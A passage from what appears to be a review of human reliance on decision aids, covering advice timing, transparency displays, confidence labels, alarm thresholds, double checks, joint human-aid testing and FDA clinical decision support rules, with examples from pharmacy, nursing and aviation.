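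An expert can move a numerical estimate partway towards the AI's, which a radiologist can't do after marking a finding as absent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which used the same tumour-cell task as Rosbach and colleagues, experts who had already made their own estimates moved about halfway towards the AI's on average. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

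The best order may also depend on how difficult the case is. *The Devil's Advocate* reports an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos, with advice given either before or after they decided. Deciding first helped in cases of medium difficulty but could reduce performance in difficult ones. The researchers argue that performance fell because senior experts' professional identity makes them resist advice that openly contradicts a judgment they have made. A simpler possible explanation is that first judgments on very hard cases are often wrong, and people tend to defend their first judgments whatever their status.

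People can record a first answer without much thought. In a reasoning task in *Borrowed or kept?*, people who developed their own reasoning before using an AI produced better assisted work than those who adopted its output. They spent longer on the task (14.2 minutes against 13.1) and reported more effort, so the extra work may explain part of the benefit. The veterinary radiologists took about the same time whether they saw the advice before or after deciding, and those who decided first often spent little time on the advice.

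No experiment has varied all these features separately. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on the timing of advice about whether faces matched and concluded that no single arrangement suits every use. Checking pills has some of the features that seem to favour advice after a first decision. The pharmacist makes one judgment, can look at the bottle again in seconds and learns which pill feature the aid flagged as wrong. Whether she would benefit depends on how often the aid is right when its answer differs from hers.

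### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Pharmacists in the experiment learned the right answer after every check, but in many jobs users can judge an aid only by whether it agrees with them. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, tested this situation with 59 trainee teachers, who received no feedback. The trainees predicted students' final grades from eight facts about each student, such as earlier grades and absences. Half saw an AI's prediction before making their own, and half made their own first.

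The order had no significant effect on the size of the trainees' errors or on their trust. Trust was much higher when the trainee and the AI agreed, averaging about 6.0 on a seven-point scale, than when they differed, when it averaged about 4.3. The trainees may have lost trust because the AI disagreed with them, or they may have departed from its predictions because they already doubted them. In either case, users could give high trust ratings to an aid that often repeats their mistakes under these conditions.

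Trainees who predicted before seeing the advice were less confident in their final answers, but the order made no overall difference to accuracy. Wang and colleagues propose that frequent disagreement lowers users' confidence, then their trust, and then their accuracy. In their statistical model, however, greater confidence was directly associated with larger errors, so lower confidence could help users as well as harm them.

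People's ratings of advice can also move in the opposite direction from their behaviour. In an investment task in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people whose first ranking of stocks was further from the AI's tended to move more towards the AI's ranking (a correlation of 0.40), but were less inclined to judge its advice right (−0.23). The first correlation is partly expected, because people who start further away have more room to move. Still, a designer who looked only at the ratings would conclude that disagreement had made the advice less influential.

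### When a client sees the aid correct an expert

The person who receives the final decision may also form a view of the expert and the aid. In Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, 157 people played students choosing university courses with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid course. The adviser then found the error in a rule book, or an AI found it, either automatically or at the adviser's request. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

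Participants rated how likely they were to use the adviser again on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Who checked the schedule | No error | Error, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| AI, at the adviser's request | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Errors significantly reduced trust in the adviser, even though they did no lasting harm. Trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it caught them. Trust in the adviser seemed to fall less when the AI stepped in, but the differences between the three arrangements were not significant, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

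One reason the AI got no credit may be that it was always right. Participants compared an AI that had correctly found an error with one that had correctly found no error. They also did not use the AI themselves, so their ratings are weak evidence of how an expert responds to being corrected.

The pharmacists rated their trust in the aid an average of 2.8 points higher after it correctly challenged a wrong fill they had accepted. Their trust barely changed when it correctly challenged their rejection of a right fill. At those rates, the aid would have to catch six or seven of a pharmacist's mistakes to regain the trust it lost by wrongly challenging one correct decision.

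## Showing users what information the aid used

When an aid's output conflicts with a pharmacist's decision, she has to work out which is wrong. This is easier if she can see what information the aid used. Researchers call showing this information "transparency", but they use the word for displays with very different content, and each kind of display helps prevent different mistakes.

### Four things a screen can reveal

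Suppose a nurse is preparing a drug for a six-year-old who weighs 18 kg. At 15 mg per kilogram, the right dose is 270 mg. She types 28 instead of 18, and the aid recommends 420 mg. Both weights are possible at that age, so a range check accepts the entry. The screen could add four lines:

1. The kinds of information the aid uses: "Uses weight, age and kidney function. Does not check allergies."
2. The values it received: "Weight 28 kg, age 6, kidney function normal."
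3. The raw evidence: the reading of 18.2 kg that the ward scales recorded that morning.
4. Its confidence: "97% confident that this dose is safe."

The first line is the same for every patient, so it can't reveal the wrong weight, but it could stop the nurse from assuming that the aid has checked for allergies. The received values could reveal the error if she sees 28 and remembers 18. They would not help if she had misread the scales as 28 kg, because the screen would match her belief. The recorded reading could expose either mistake, provided she looks at it and the scales are accurate.

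A low confidence figure could prompt her to check a doubtful recommendation, but here the figure is high because the dose would be safe for a child of 28 kg.

### Telling users which factors the aid weighs

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested the first kind of information in a simulated ship-steering task. An aid advised 72 students to turn left, turn right or stay on course to avoid another ship. It made 32 recommendations to turn, of which 28 (87.5%) were correct. The rules of the road at sea favoured a right turn, which takes the ship behind the other one, but a left turn was sometimes better.

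In this experiment, "transparency" meant that the students learned from instructions before the task which factors the aid used: how far apart the ships would pass, how far their own ship would stray from its course, and the rules of the road. Nothing on the screen explained individual recommendations.

The students followed 72% of the correct recommendations to turn, compared with 66% in an earlier study of an aid that ignored the rules. For left turns, which broke the rules, the figures were 61% and 48%. Pharmer and colleagues conclude that students were more willing to follow advice that broke the rules when they knew the aid had taken the rules into account.

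The evidence for this is weak. Every student received the instructions, so their effect can only be judged against the earlier study, which used a different algorithm. The paper also gives two sets of figures for that study. Compliance hardly changed from the set in the introduction, which reports that participants followed 71% of the advice overall and 63% of the advice to turn left.

The abstract reports that the instructions also improved performance, but according to the paper's general discussion, the ships passed no further apart than in the earlier study. Students steered more safely when they followed correct advice to turn, passing the other ship at an average distance of 61 pixels instead of 32 (a large effect, partial eta squared = 0.40). This is evidence that the advice was good, but it doesn't show that the instructions helped. Students also followed 68% of the wrong recommendations,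 almost the same rate as for correct ones, though this was lower than the 85% in the earlier study.

### Displaying the values the aid worked with

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested more detailed displays in a military planning task. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot each one. Conditions such as rain or traffic change some of these figures. A map shows the original figures and the conditions, and an aid recommends a vehicle. The aid makes mistakes when it leaves out a condition or miscalculates its effect.

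In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. The basic display showed the weight the aid gave to time, fuel and visibility. The detailed display added the conditions the aid had counted, how much it had added or subtracted for each, and the resulting scores. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the aid's chart.

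| | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| All decisions correct (calculated) | 83% | 87% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

In one of the paper's tables, the two figures in the first row are swapped, but the paper's text and other results agree with the order given here. The detailed display raised acceptance of correct advice by 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but did not significantly change how often students rejected wrong advice. In 20 practice missions without the aid, the students were correct about 83% of the time, so the aid seems to have improved their decisions only with the detailed display.

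*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) used the same task with 193 participants. The aid's information was accurate on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. Everyone saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. With "high transparency", they also saw which conditions had gone into those scores and how much each contributed. Participants chose a vehicle and judged whether the aid's information was accurate. Accepting correct advice counted as a success only if they got both right.

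The extra detail raised this success rate from 88% to 94% (a partial eta squared of 0.13). It helped most with the less reliable aid. Participants who saw only the final scores succeeded less often with that aid than with the more reliable one, a difference of 1.06 standard deviations. With the extra detail, the aid's reliability did not significantly affect success. People who could see how the aid had reached a recommendation could judge that recommendation itself, instead of rejecting it because the aid was often wrong.

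The detail did not help participants reject the more reliable aid's wrong recommendations. They rejected 65% of them with the detail and 67% without it. With the less reliable aid and the same detail, they rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check an aid less closely when it is usually right, although the study did not track where participants looked.

Another possible reason is that rejecting wrong advice takes more steps. A user only has to see that the chart agrees with the map to accept right advice, but to reject wrong advice they have to notice a missing symbol or wrong number, then work out whether the mistake changes the answer. In both experiments, the aid sometimes made an error that was too small to affect its recommendation.

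### Confidence estimates

In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed half of their 56 students the ship aid's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. The aid's advice to turn was now right 75% of the time. Students who saw the percentages followed 75.3% of this advice and the others followed 72.2%, but the difference was not significant. The test statistic implies an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, not the 0.49 printed in the paper. Showing the percentages also made no significant difference to safety or trust.

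The percentages may have failed partly because they understated how much the aid's accuracy varied:

| Difficulty of the situation | Displayed confidence | Advice that was correct | Advice that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

A student who took the percentages at face value would have treated perfect advice and nearly random advice much the same. The last column averages the students who saw the percentages and those who did not. Pharmer and colleagues had expected students to rely on the aid more in hard situations. They suggest that students instead learned from feedback that the aid made more mistakes in those situations, in which case the percentages added little to what they already knew.

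Tatasciore and colleagues also tested confidence information in their 2024 experiment by showing about half of the students whether the aid was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The aid was actually right 90% of the time when it was highly confident and 60% of the time when it was somewhat confident.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
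| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

The students clearly used the labels, but the decisions this improved were offset by those it made worse. They were right about 85% of the time with the labels and 84% without them. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so that label alone was no reason to reject the advice and could help only by prompting a closer check. Students took longer over this advice, but they were no better at telling whether it was right, even with the detailed display.

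Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Showing pilots the aid's confidence made them less likely to follow wrong advice. When the aid's confidence was low, it was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well just by rejecting its advice. Confidence estimates may therefore be most useful when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong.

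Confidence displays are least useful when the aid cannot detect its own error, as with the pharmacy histogram that showed near certainty for both wrong approvals. Students rejected fewer of the vehicle aid's mistakes when it was "highly confident", so a high confidence figure can make such errors harder to catch.

### The raw data behind a snow forecast

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a master's thesis from Colorado State University, tested whether people benefit from seeing an aid's raw data. Students received a snowfall forecast and decided whether to close a school, which was the right choice if at least 6 inches fell. The forecasts pointed to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others. In half of the trials, students also saw the temperature, humidity, air pressure and whether the wind was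 carrying the storm towards the school.

The thesis has two experiments, in which the forecasts were wrong for different reasons. In the first, with 208 students, the errors came from the environment. The raw data supported the forecast, but the weather turned out differently, so nobody could have spotted the error in advance. In the second, with 163 students, the errors came from the algorithm. The raw data matched the snow that later fell, so a student who could interpret the data might have noticed that the forecast was wrong.

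| Effect of adding raw data | Errors from the environment | Errors from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the decision (six-point scale) | Rose by 0.39 | Rose by 0.62 |
| Odds of following the forecast | No clear change | Fell by about 41% |
| Odds of a correct decision | Fell by about 29% | No clear change |

When the raw data could reveal errors, students followed the forecasts less but made no more correct decisions, so they must have rejected right forecasts as well as wrong ones. The source of the errors may matter, but the thesis doesn't establish this, because the difference between the experiments was not significant for following the forecast (*p* = 0.33) or for accuracy (*p* = 0.07).

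The apparent harm in the first experiment may also have come from the choice of forecasts, because the trials with raw data used a different set from those without. According to Short, students were especially unlikely to follow a forecast of exactly 6 inches. A student who kept the school open whenever the forecast was 6 inches, and otherwise followed the forecast, would do worse in the trials with raw data even without looking at the data. With the less reliable forecasts, this student would be right in 8 of the 10 trials without raw data and 7 of the 10 with it. With the more reliable forecasts, the scores would be 9 and 7.

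The data were also hard to interpret. Two signs of heavy snow could mean 4 to 6 inches and three could mean 6 to 8, so either could mean 6 inches, the amount at which the decision changed. Students did not learn these ranges, and several said that the data confused them. Even so, 78% of students in the first experiment and 84% in the second preferred forecasts with raw data. More than half in each experiment thought those forecasts were more accurate, although they were not. Trained forecasters might use the same data much better.

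### Does more visibility lead to better reliance?

Showing users how an aid reached its advice is meant to help them accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger than for the second. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments that used the vehicle task. With a more detailed display, participants accepted more correct advice, decided faster and trusted the aid more, but they did not reject more wrong advice. All six experiments used the same task and came from the same research group, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

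On average, more detailed explanations did not make wrong advice more persuasive in these experiments. The combined analysis found that detail increased participants' bias towards agreeing with the aid, but that measure shifts whenever people accept more right advice and the same amount of wrong advice, which is roughly what happened. Detail can make wrong advice more persuasive, though. In an earlier study of uncrewed vehicles, Bhaskara and colleagues found that people rejected wrong advice less often when they had more detail.

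Reading a display also takes time. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students did the vehicle task with different amounts of information, and correct decisions took:

- 14.2 seconds with no added information
- 19.9 seconds with the system's final scores for each vehicle
- 15.7 seconds with the final scores and the adjustments behind them

The fullest display slowed students by only 1.5 seconds, while the scores alone slowed them by almost 6. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the smaller delay to the fullest display's simple graphics. Students who saw only the scores may also have had to redo the calculations to check them.

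The same experiment tested whether people look more carefully when they get information but no recommendation. They did, but only slightly. They judged the information's accuracy correctly 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. They chose the right vehicle 85% of the time without recommendations and 89% with them. The added information improved their choices only when they also had a recommendation.

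Designers could avoid cluttering the screen by letting users open the details when they want them. Tatasciore and colleagues tried this in 2025 with two groups of students (73 and 88) and an aid that was right 80% of the time. The groups opened the detailed display on 39% and 43% of missions, and 33 of the 161 students never opened it. The students made no better use of the aid's advice than when they had no choice of display. In the first group, students tended to open the details for missions they had rated as difficult, but did not open them more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

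### When the user supplied the information

None of these experiments tested human-processed information. The ship, vehicle and weather aids all worked from simulated data that no participant had selected, entered or judged, and the pharmacists who saw the histogram had not filled the bottles themselves. Any conclusion about people who see their own entries on the screen is an inference from these results.

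The vehicle task comes closest, because an aid that overlooks the rain has incomplete information and the user can compare its chart with the map. Students in the 2024 experiment still accepted 27% of the wrong advice, even with the chart and map both on the screen. People may do better with their own entries, since rereading one typed weight is easier than checking a chart full of adjustments. But a nurse who typed 28 by mistake may see the number she expects, as pilots did when they compared two aircraft weights, and she may have no second source to check it against.

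Optional details may also be a poor safeguard against entry errors. Students opened them mainly for missions that seemed difficult. A mistyped weight does not make a case look difficult, so the nurse would have no particular reason to open a panel showing the 28.

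## Design choices, testing and legal duties

A designer can have the ward scales send their reading straight to the dose calculator, so that the nurse cannot type 28 by mistake and miss the error. The calculator may still receive another child's reading, or a reading from faulty scales. Each design choice prevents some errors, leaves others in place and has drawbacks.

### What the aid receives

An aid can catch more of the user's mistakes if its evidence comes from a point before the user could have made them, or shows their result directly. A designer of a pharmacy aid has at least three options:

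| The aid receives | Pharmacist takes the wrong stock bottle | Stock bottle contains the wrong pills | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug name she types | Missed if she believes it is the right one | Missed | Typing time |
| A scan of the stock bottle's barcode | Caught | Missed | A scan for every fill |
| A photograph of the filled bottle | Usually caught | Usually caught | False alarms when the aid misreads pills |

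The photograph covers the most errors, but the aid has to recognise the pills. At its normal accuracy, the Michigan pill checker would give a community pharmacy about 18 false alarms a week. A barcode needs almost no interpretation. A pharmacy could use both, but neither would reveal that a clerk had entered the wrong prescription.

Developers may face this choice too late. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that machine learning developers usually assume the data have already been collected, whereas safety engineers first specify what data to collect and how good they must be. A hospital that trains a model on its existing records is limited to the tests its clinicians happened to order and what they wrote down.

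An aid can also receive both the evidence and the user's reasoning. A report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines a critiquing system as software that takes a description of the problem and the user's partial or final solution, then criticises the solution. Such a system can work with limited knowledge because it can point out a mistake without being able to solve the whole problem. The report recommends critiquing systems for open-ended work and for users who do not want to hand over the decision.

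In a blood bank, for example, a technologist may need to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. She mixes the patient's serum with red cells whose surface markers are known, and if a cell does not react, she can usually rule out antibodies to its markers. If she wrongly rules out an antibody early on, every later step builds on that mistake. A critiquing system that has the test results can alert her immediately, while the mistake is still easy to trace.

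Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who used a system of this kind with technologists who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the system had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate (*p* < 0.000005). This is strong evidence that the system helped, but it does not show that criticising users' work is better than giving them an answer, because no group used an aid that solved the cases by itself.

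A language model that critiques a person's conclusion may copy it, as described earlier. A system that applies fixed rules to the test results does not have this problem, because the technologist's opinion cannot change which cells reacted. However, experts have to write the rules, and the system will not flag a mistake that no rule covers.

### A second source that bypasses the user

Hospitals often ask a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the dose alone before seeing the first nurse's answer. In a primed double check, the first nurse gives the answer first ("that's 420 milligrams, isn't it?") and the second nurse confirms it.

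Suppose the first nurse gets 2% of doses wrong. If a second nurse checks independently and misses one in ten of those errors, 0.2% of doses are still wrong after the check. If hearing the first nurse's answer makes the second nurse miss half of the errors, 1% are still wrong. Both checks leave the same two signatures on the chart, so a reader could not tell from the record which kind was done.

Even an independent calculation will not catch the error if both nurses start from the same wrong weight, as the two LATAM pilots did when they typed the same spoken number. A real second check needs independent input as well as independent arithmetic, so the second nurse would need to read the scales herself or weigh the child again.

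Double checks also take time. At 20 seconds each, checking all 1,215 of a community pharmacy's weekly prescriptions would take a second person almost seven hours. A pharmacy could limit the check to drugs that are dangerous in the wrong dose, but the second person would then miss any such drug put by mistake in a bottle meant for a harmless one.

Software can make some of these comparisons instead. On the Emirates flight, the laptop held a weight of 262.9 tonnes and the flight management system held 361.9 tonnes. With a data link between them, software could have compared the two numbers automatically. Software applies the same test on every flight, even when the crew is distracted. This check would catch typing errors but not a wrong loadsheet, since both numbers come from the loadsheet.

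A physical measurement can catch a wrong loadsheet too. With the same engine thrust, and ignoring friction and air resistance, acceleration is inversely proportional to weight. The Emirates aircraft would therefore have accelerated about 27% more slowly than the laptop's calculation assumed:

1 − 262.9 / 361.9 = 0.27

The LATAM aircraft's shortfall would have been about 30%. An on-board system that measured acceleration could have raised an alarm in both cases, whatever the pilots had typed or said. The four Emirates pilots felt the acceleration and thought it was normal.

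Small errors are harder to catch by comparing an aircraft's acceleration with the expected value. The Qantas loadsheet left out 4,291 kg. If the 737 weighed 65 tonnes, it would have accelerated about 7% more slowly than expected, and a system that allowed a 10% difference for runway slope and engine variation would not have issued a warning.

An acceleration check also comes late, when the aircraft is already moving. A false alarm could make the crew abandon a safe take-off, which carries its own risks. Weight sensors in the landing gear would allow a check at the gate, but the airline would have to install, calibrate and maintain them. Comparing the two typed weights is much cheaper and would have caught the Emirates error.

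### Where to set the warning threshold

Many aids calculate a score and warn the user when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more mistakes but also causes more needless rechecks.

Suppose a pill checker gives every bottle a mismatch score. Scores for right fills average 0 and scores for wrong fills average 3.5, and both follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Of 100,000 bottles, 1,500 are wrong:

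| Warn when the score exceeds | Wrong bottles approved | Right bottles flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 238 | 612 | 67% |
| 2.0 | 100 | 2,241 | 38% |
| 1.5 | 34 | 6,580 | 18% |
| 1.0 | 9 | 15,627 | 9% |

Each step down the table adds more needless rechecks per wrong approval prevented than the one before. Lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 2.0 adds about 12, the next step adds 66 and the last adds 365. If a recheck takes 15 seconds, preventing one wrong approval takes 3 minutes of work at the first step, 16 minutes at the second and an hour and a half at the third.

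Those figures hold only if every wrong bottle the aid approves reaches a patient. If the pharmacist would catch nine in ten of them herself, whatever the aid advised, keeping one wrong bottle from a patient takes ten times as long, or about 15 hours at the last step. It takes less time if she tends to miss the same wrong bottles as the aid, because more of the extra warnings would then concern wrong bottles she was about to dispense.

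Too many false alarms can also cancel the benefit of a more sensitive aid. Lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 increases the number of mistakes the aid flags from 1,400 to 1,466. If she had been rechecking every flagged bottle, and the additional false alarms led her to dismiss more than about 4.5% of warnings without looking, she would catch fewer mistakes than before. The best threshold therefore depends on how people respond to warnings, which the developer can't learn by testing the software alone.

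A designer can use a low threshold for dangerous drugs and a higher one for the rest. Ninety minutes of rechecking is worthwhile if it stops a fatal mix-up, but hard to justify if it only stops a swap between two manufacturers' versions of the same tablet. Somebody has to keep a list of dangerous drugs up to date, and the system has to check both the prescribed drug and the drug in the bottle against it.

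No practical threshold catches errors that the aid makes with high confidence, such as the two wrong approvals in the Michigan trial. A take-off calculator given a mistyped weight is a more extreme case, because it has no score that reflects the mistake. Catching these errors requires a different source of evidence.

### When an input is missing or implausible

An aid that lacks a value can stop, continue with a warning or fill in a typical value. Filling in a value is the most convenient option and the easiest to overlook. If a dose calculator assumes normal kidney function whenever the test result is missing, its output for a patient with failing kidneys looks the same as an output based on a real result.

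The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, recommends in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that the output show professionals when input is missing, corrupted or unexpected. In one example, software uses daily step counts to suggest follow-up for a patient with chronic lung disease. It also shows how many days of data are missing and whether the counts vary a lot. A doctor can then judge whether a low average reflects worsening disease or days when the patient didn't wear the pedometer.

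Implausible values are harder to handle, because some patients really are unusual. A range check for six-year-olds accepts 28 kg. A check against the last recorded weight of 18.2 kg would flag it as a 54% increase. But if the limit were 20%, the check would also flag many healthy children who were last weighed two years ago. The designer can reduce these false alarms by widening the limit as the old reading ages, but the check will then miss more errors in children who rarely visit.

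A firm stop prevents the user from using a wrong value, but it can block a correct one in an emergency. It may also encourage users to enter anything the software accepts, as the loan officers did when they changed applications until the score passed. A softer design lets the nurse continue after weighing the child again or giving a reason, and marks the dose as based on an unconfirmed weight. This works only if she doesn't click through the warning from habit.

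The wording of a warning matters as much as the check that triggers it. On the LATAM flight, "V-SPEEDS UNAVAILABLE" showed the pilots what was missing but not what might be wrong. A message such as "Speeds do not fit a weight of 328 tonnes: check the weight used on the tablet" would have directed them to the error. A safer design would also use the last valid weight to keep blocking dangerously low speeds after a failed calculation, although it might then reject correct speeds after a real change in load.

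### Testing people and aids together

A developer can measure an aid's accuracy without users, but needs users to measure how its errors affect them. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes Joint Activity Testing, which measures people's performance with an aid across cases where the aid performs well, moderately or poorly.

In one study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant rating patients who had emergencies high and the others low. Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

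Compared with working alone, participants performed 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. The notes alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

The algorithm did poorly on cases that nurses found easy when they worked alone, but once the nurses saw its misleading predictions, they got those cases wrong as well. Seeing an aid's advice can therefore create overlap between its errors and the user's. Separate tests would have missed this and suggested that the nurses, who made different errors when working alone, could correct the algorithm.

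An average can conceal this harm. Suppose that predictions are as misleading as the worst ones in one case in ten and as good as the best ones in the other nine. Using the middle of each range, performance would change by:

0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 108% = +43%

Average performance looks excellent, but participants do much worse in one case in ten. If those cases are the emergencies, the aid may do more harm than good.

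Most participants were students, who rated written cases and could not visit the patient or call a colleague. Practising nurses may recover from bad predictions more often. However, Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover. They are promoting their own method and acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. They also warn against simply patching each failure found in testing, because no test covers every situation and a patch can add new faults. They would rather designers helped users recognise and recover from unexpected errors.

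No participant in their study had supplied or selected the patient data, so the study did not involve human-processed input. A test plan for checking aids needs to also include cases where the user has made a mistake.

### A test plan for checking aids

The first step is to record what users decide without advice. If the aid will give advice after a first decision, the test can use that decision. If advice will come with the evidence, a separate group should judge the same cases unaided, because asking everyone to decide first changes the way they work. Researchers can then sort the results into four groups:

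| User without advice | Aid | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | How often users keep the right answer, and how long they take |
| Right | Wrong | How often users give up the right answer |
| Wrong | Right | How often users correct their mistake |
| Wrong | Wrong | How often users keep their mistake |

When the unaided answers come from a separate group, the table shows how often people in general get each case right, not what each aided user would have decided without the aid.

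When there are more than two possible answers, the last row should separate wrong confirmations from wrong identifications that still gave a warning, because students in the rotation task responded very differently to the two. Researchers should also publish how many decisions and how many different cases are behind each rate.

Wrong confirmations are too rare to study by waiting for them. To estimate within about 10 percentage points how often users accept them, researchers need roughly 96 independent cases. If 1.5% of bottles are filled wrongly and the aid approves 8.3% of those, getting that many cases would take about 77,000 bottles. Researchers have to plant errors instead, and they should use many different pairs of drugs so that the result does not depend on one unusual tablet.

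Users who meet planted errors often become more watchful, so a second, longer test should include only a few errors among hundreds of correct approvals. AHRQ also lists deskilling, in which clinicians lose the ability to do a task unaided, as a possible long-term effect. A one-day test can't detect that, but repeating the unaided block after several months could.

The other drawback is that someone other than the user makes the planted error. A pharmacist who finds the wrong pills in a bottle somebody else filled has not already misread the imprint herself. Secretly swapping the pills after she fills a bottle would not solve this, because she might notice that they look different. To study real mistakes, researchers could have pharmacists fill many bottles from shelves of similar-looking drugs, under realistic time pressure and with dummy patients. This would take longer, but it would test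 something that both pharmacist experiments left out.

Researchers should record whether users opened the bottle as well as their final decision. They should also ask for a trust rating both before and after revealing the right answer. The first rating could help explain what the user did, and the change between the two would show how learning the outcome affected trust.

### Comparing raw and processed input directly

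The type of input could affect users in two ways. It changes which errors the aid makes, and it may change how much weight users give to its agreement. An experiment with a dose calculator could separate these effects by assigning nurses at random to three groups:

1. Nurses type the child's weight, and the aid uses what they typed.
2. Nurses type the weight for the record, but the aid uses a reading sent by the scales.
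3. Nurses type the weight and get the same advice as they would in the first group, but the screen states that the aid used the scales.

Nurses in the first and third groups get advice of the same quality but have different beliefs about its source. If those in the third group accept more wrong doses, they are giving extra weight to advice they think is independent. Nurses in the second and third groups share a belief about the source but get different advice, so comparing them shows how many errors the scales prevent. The researchers would be deceiving the third group, so they would have to use simulated patients and explain the deception afterwards.

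Suppose one group accepts 75% of wrong confirmations and another accepts 60%. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 150 independent decisions in each group. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so they can't be counted as independent. If each nurse saw five wrong confirmations and the correlation between her decisions was 0.2, each group would need about 54 nurses. A sample of that size is feasible, though larger than in any of the pharmacist experiments.

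Laboratory results still need to be confirmed in practice, but few studies do this. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, found 13 reports that met its criteria, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI in live work. After launch, a pharmacy could reopen a random sample of approved bottles, because wrong approvals would otherwise go unnoticed. If one approved bottle in 620 is wrong, finding ten errors would take about 6,200 inspections, so small pharmacies would have to pool their results.

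### US rules on clinical decision support

The kind of information an aid receives also affects its legal status in the United States. A law of December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The guidance that FDA issued on 29 January 2026 explains four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests on samples, or patterns and signals from devices such as heart monitors.
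2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives one specific answer normally fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. The guidance is not legally binding, although the law behind it is.

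*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), compares pairs of nearly identical products. In one pair, the software turns a radiologist's findings into a summary with a recommended diagnosis. FDA applies enforcement discretion to the version that uses only those findings, but the version that also analyses the image is a device under FDA oversight.

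Only the version under the stricter rules, therefore, might catch a tumour that the radiologist missed, which could discourage developers from adding an independent check. But the distinction has a reasonable basis, because a doctor can compare a written finding with a guideline much more easily than she can work out how a neural network interpreted an image. FDA oversight can also require evidence that the image analysis works, which matters if users will treat its agreement as a second opinion.

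Device regulation does not always follow the difference between raw and processed input. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, although it comes from an instrument, while repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. A doctor's diagnosis also counts as medical information, so software that works from a diagnosis the user has already made can fall outside device regulation if it meets the other criteria.

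Software that uses processed input can still count as a device. FDA treats software as a device if it uses a radiologist's report to advise whether a suspected stroke patient needs a particular drug, because the decision is urgent and the software gives a specific instruction. A sepsis alarm is a device for the same reasons. FDA says automation bias increases when people must act quickly, because they have too little time to consider other information. Software that recommends treatment to patients or carers, such as an insulin calculator that uses the meals they report, is also a device.

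The fourth criterion affects what designers put on the screen. FDA gives the example of software that uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device partly because it does not show the doctor which information it considered. Listing the inputs would help to meet the criterion, but advice is not independent just because a user can review its basis. For example, a nurse can review every step of a correct calculation and still not notice that it began with 28.

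FDA's examples do not include a pill checker. Its definition of a medical image includes pictures taken for a medical purpose. That might cover a photograph of a filled bottle, although most of FDA's examples show the body or samples taken from it. A developer would need to ask FDA whether such a photograph counts.

### The EU AI Act

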